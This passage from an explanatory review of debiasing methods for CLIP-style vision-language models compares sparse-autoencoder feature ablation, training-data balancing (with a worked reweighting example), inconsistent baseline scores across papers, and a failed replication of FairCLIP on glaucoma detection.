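Switching off the gender features reduced gender skew barely more than switching off random features did. Unmodified CLIP had a gender skew between 16.7 and 21.9, depending on which of the paper's tables is used, so most of the drop came from passing the embedding through the SAE. The SAE may discard some of the information that the search results depend on. Switching off the age and race features had a more specific effect. Age bias was therefore easier to target with SAE features than with attention heads, although the two studies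 used different models and measures of bias.

The loss of accuracy depends on α. On ImageNette, an easy test with ten ImageNet classes, accuracy was 99.5% without the SAE, 97.5% at α = 0.6 and 59.1% at α = 1. The loss could be larger on tests with finer distinctions. Reducing one bias can increase another. At α = 1, switching off the age features instead of random ones lowered age skew from 90.1 to 72.7 but raised race skew from 57.6 to 63.0.

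DebiasLens also works on multimodal language models. In LLaVA-1.5, the share of questions that received significantly different answers for men and women fell from 62% to 50% at α = 0.6. The score on a general benchmark rose slightly, from 1,440 to 1,454. At α = 1, the share fell to 41%, but the benchmark score dropped to 1,152.

### Balancing the training data

Changing the data addresses the bias before or during training. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin et al., 2024) distinguishes two kinds of imbalance. Representation bias means one group appears more often than another, and association bias means a group appears more often with a particular subject, such as an occupation.

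Suppose a dataset has 600 photographs of men, 60 of them doctors, and 400 of women, 8 of them doctors. Giving the photographs of men a weight of 5/6 and those of women a weight of 5/4 makes each group count as 500. But the weighted counts are 50 male doctors and 10 female doctors, so a doctor is still five times as likely to be a man as a woman. To remove the association, the weights must also depend on occupation.

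Alabdulmohsin and colleagues designed an algorithm that balances training data to reduce both representation bias and association bias, and trained CLIP models on the balanced data. Fine-tuning on balanced data was effective against representation bias but less so against association bias. SigLIP 2, whose developers used filters from this work, links random objects with "men" far less than SigLIP does, which is consistent with the finding on representation bias. That test doesn't measure association bias, so it doesn't show whether links between gender and occupation also weakened.

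Balancing tended to improve classification but could make image-text retrieval worse. Better data and model design reduced the harm to retrieval. With a SigLIP model and quality-filtered data, balancing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77% to 77.5% and a retrieval score from 86% to 87%. However, developers must decide in advance which groups and associations to balance, and they need labels for them, which often come from an imperfect classifier.

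### Do the gains hold up?

The published gains are hard to compare because the papers start from different scores. For a ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds before any repair, Joseph and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 22.4%, Ye and colleagues report 27.5% and Zhao and colleagues report 38.1%. The weights, prompts and image processing can all affect this figure. A fair ranking would need one model, one set of prompts and test images that nobody had used to choose the settings.

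Except for SAGE, all these methods also require a person or a language model to name the bias first. This is easy for Waterbirds because its designers built in a single known shortcut. A hospital may not know that its X-ray classifier relies on text printed on the images, and removing a different shortcut would not fix that.

A repair can also fail to replicate. FairCLIP, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024, fine-tunes CLIP on eye scans and clinical notes to detect glaucoma. It adds a loss term meant to bring the distributions of image-text similarity closer together across demographic groups. Bakker and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2025 and found that the published code differed from the paper's description, so they tested both that code and a version that matched the description. They confirmed that CLIP was biased on this task and that the added loss brought the distributions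 closer together, but neither version made glaucoma detection more accurate or fairer.
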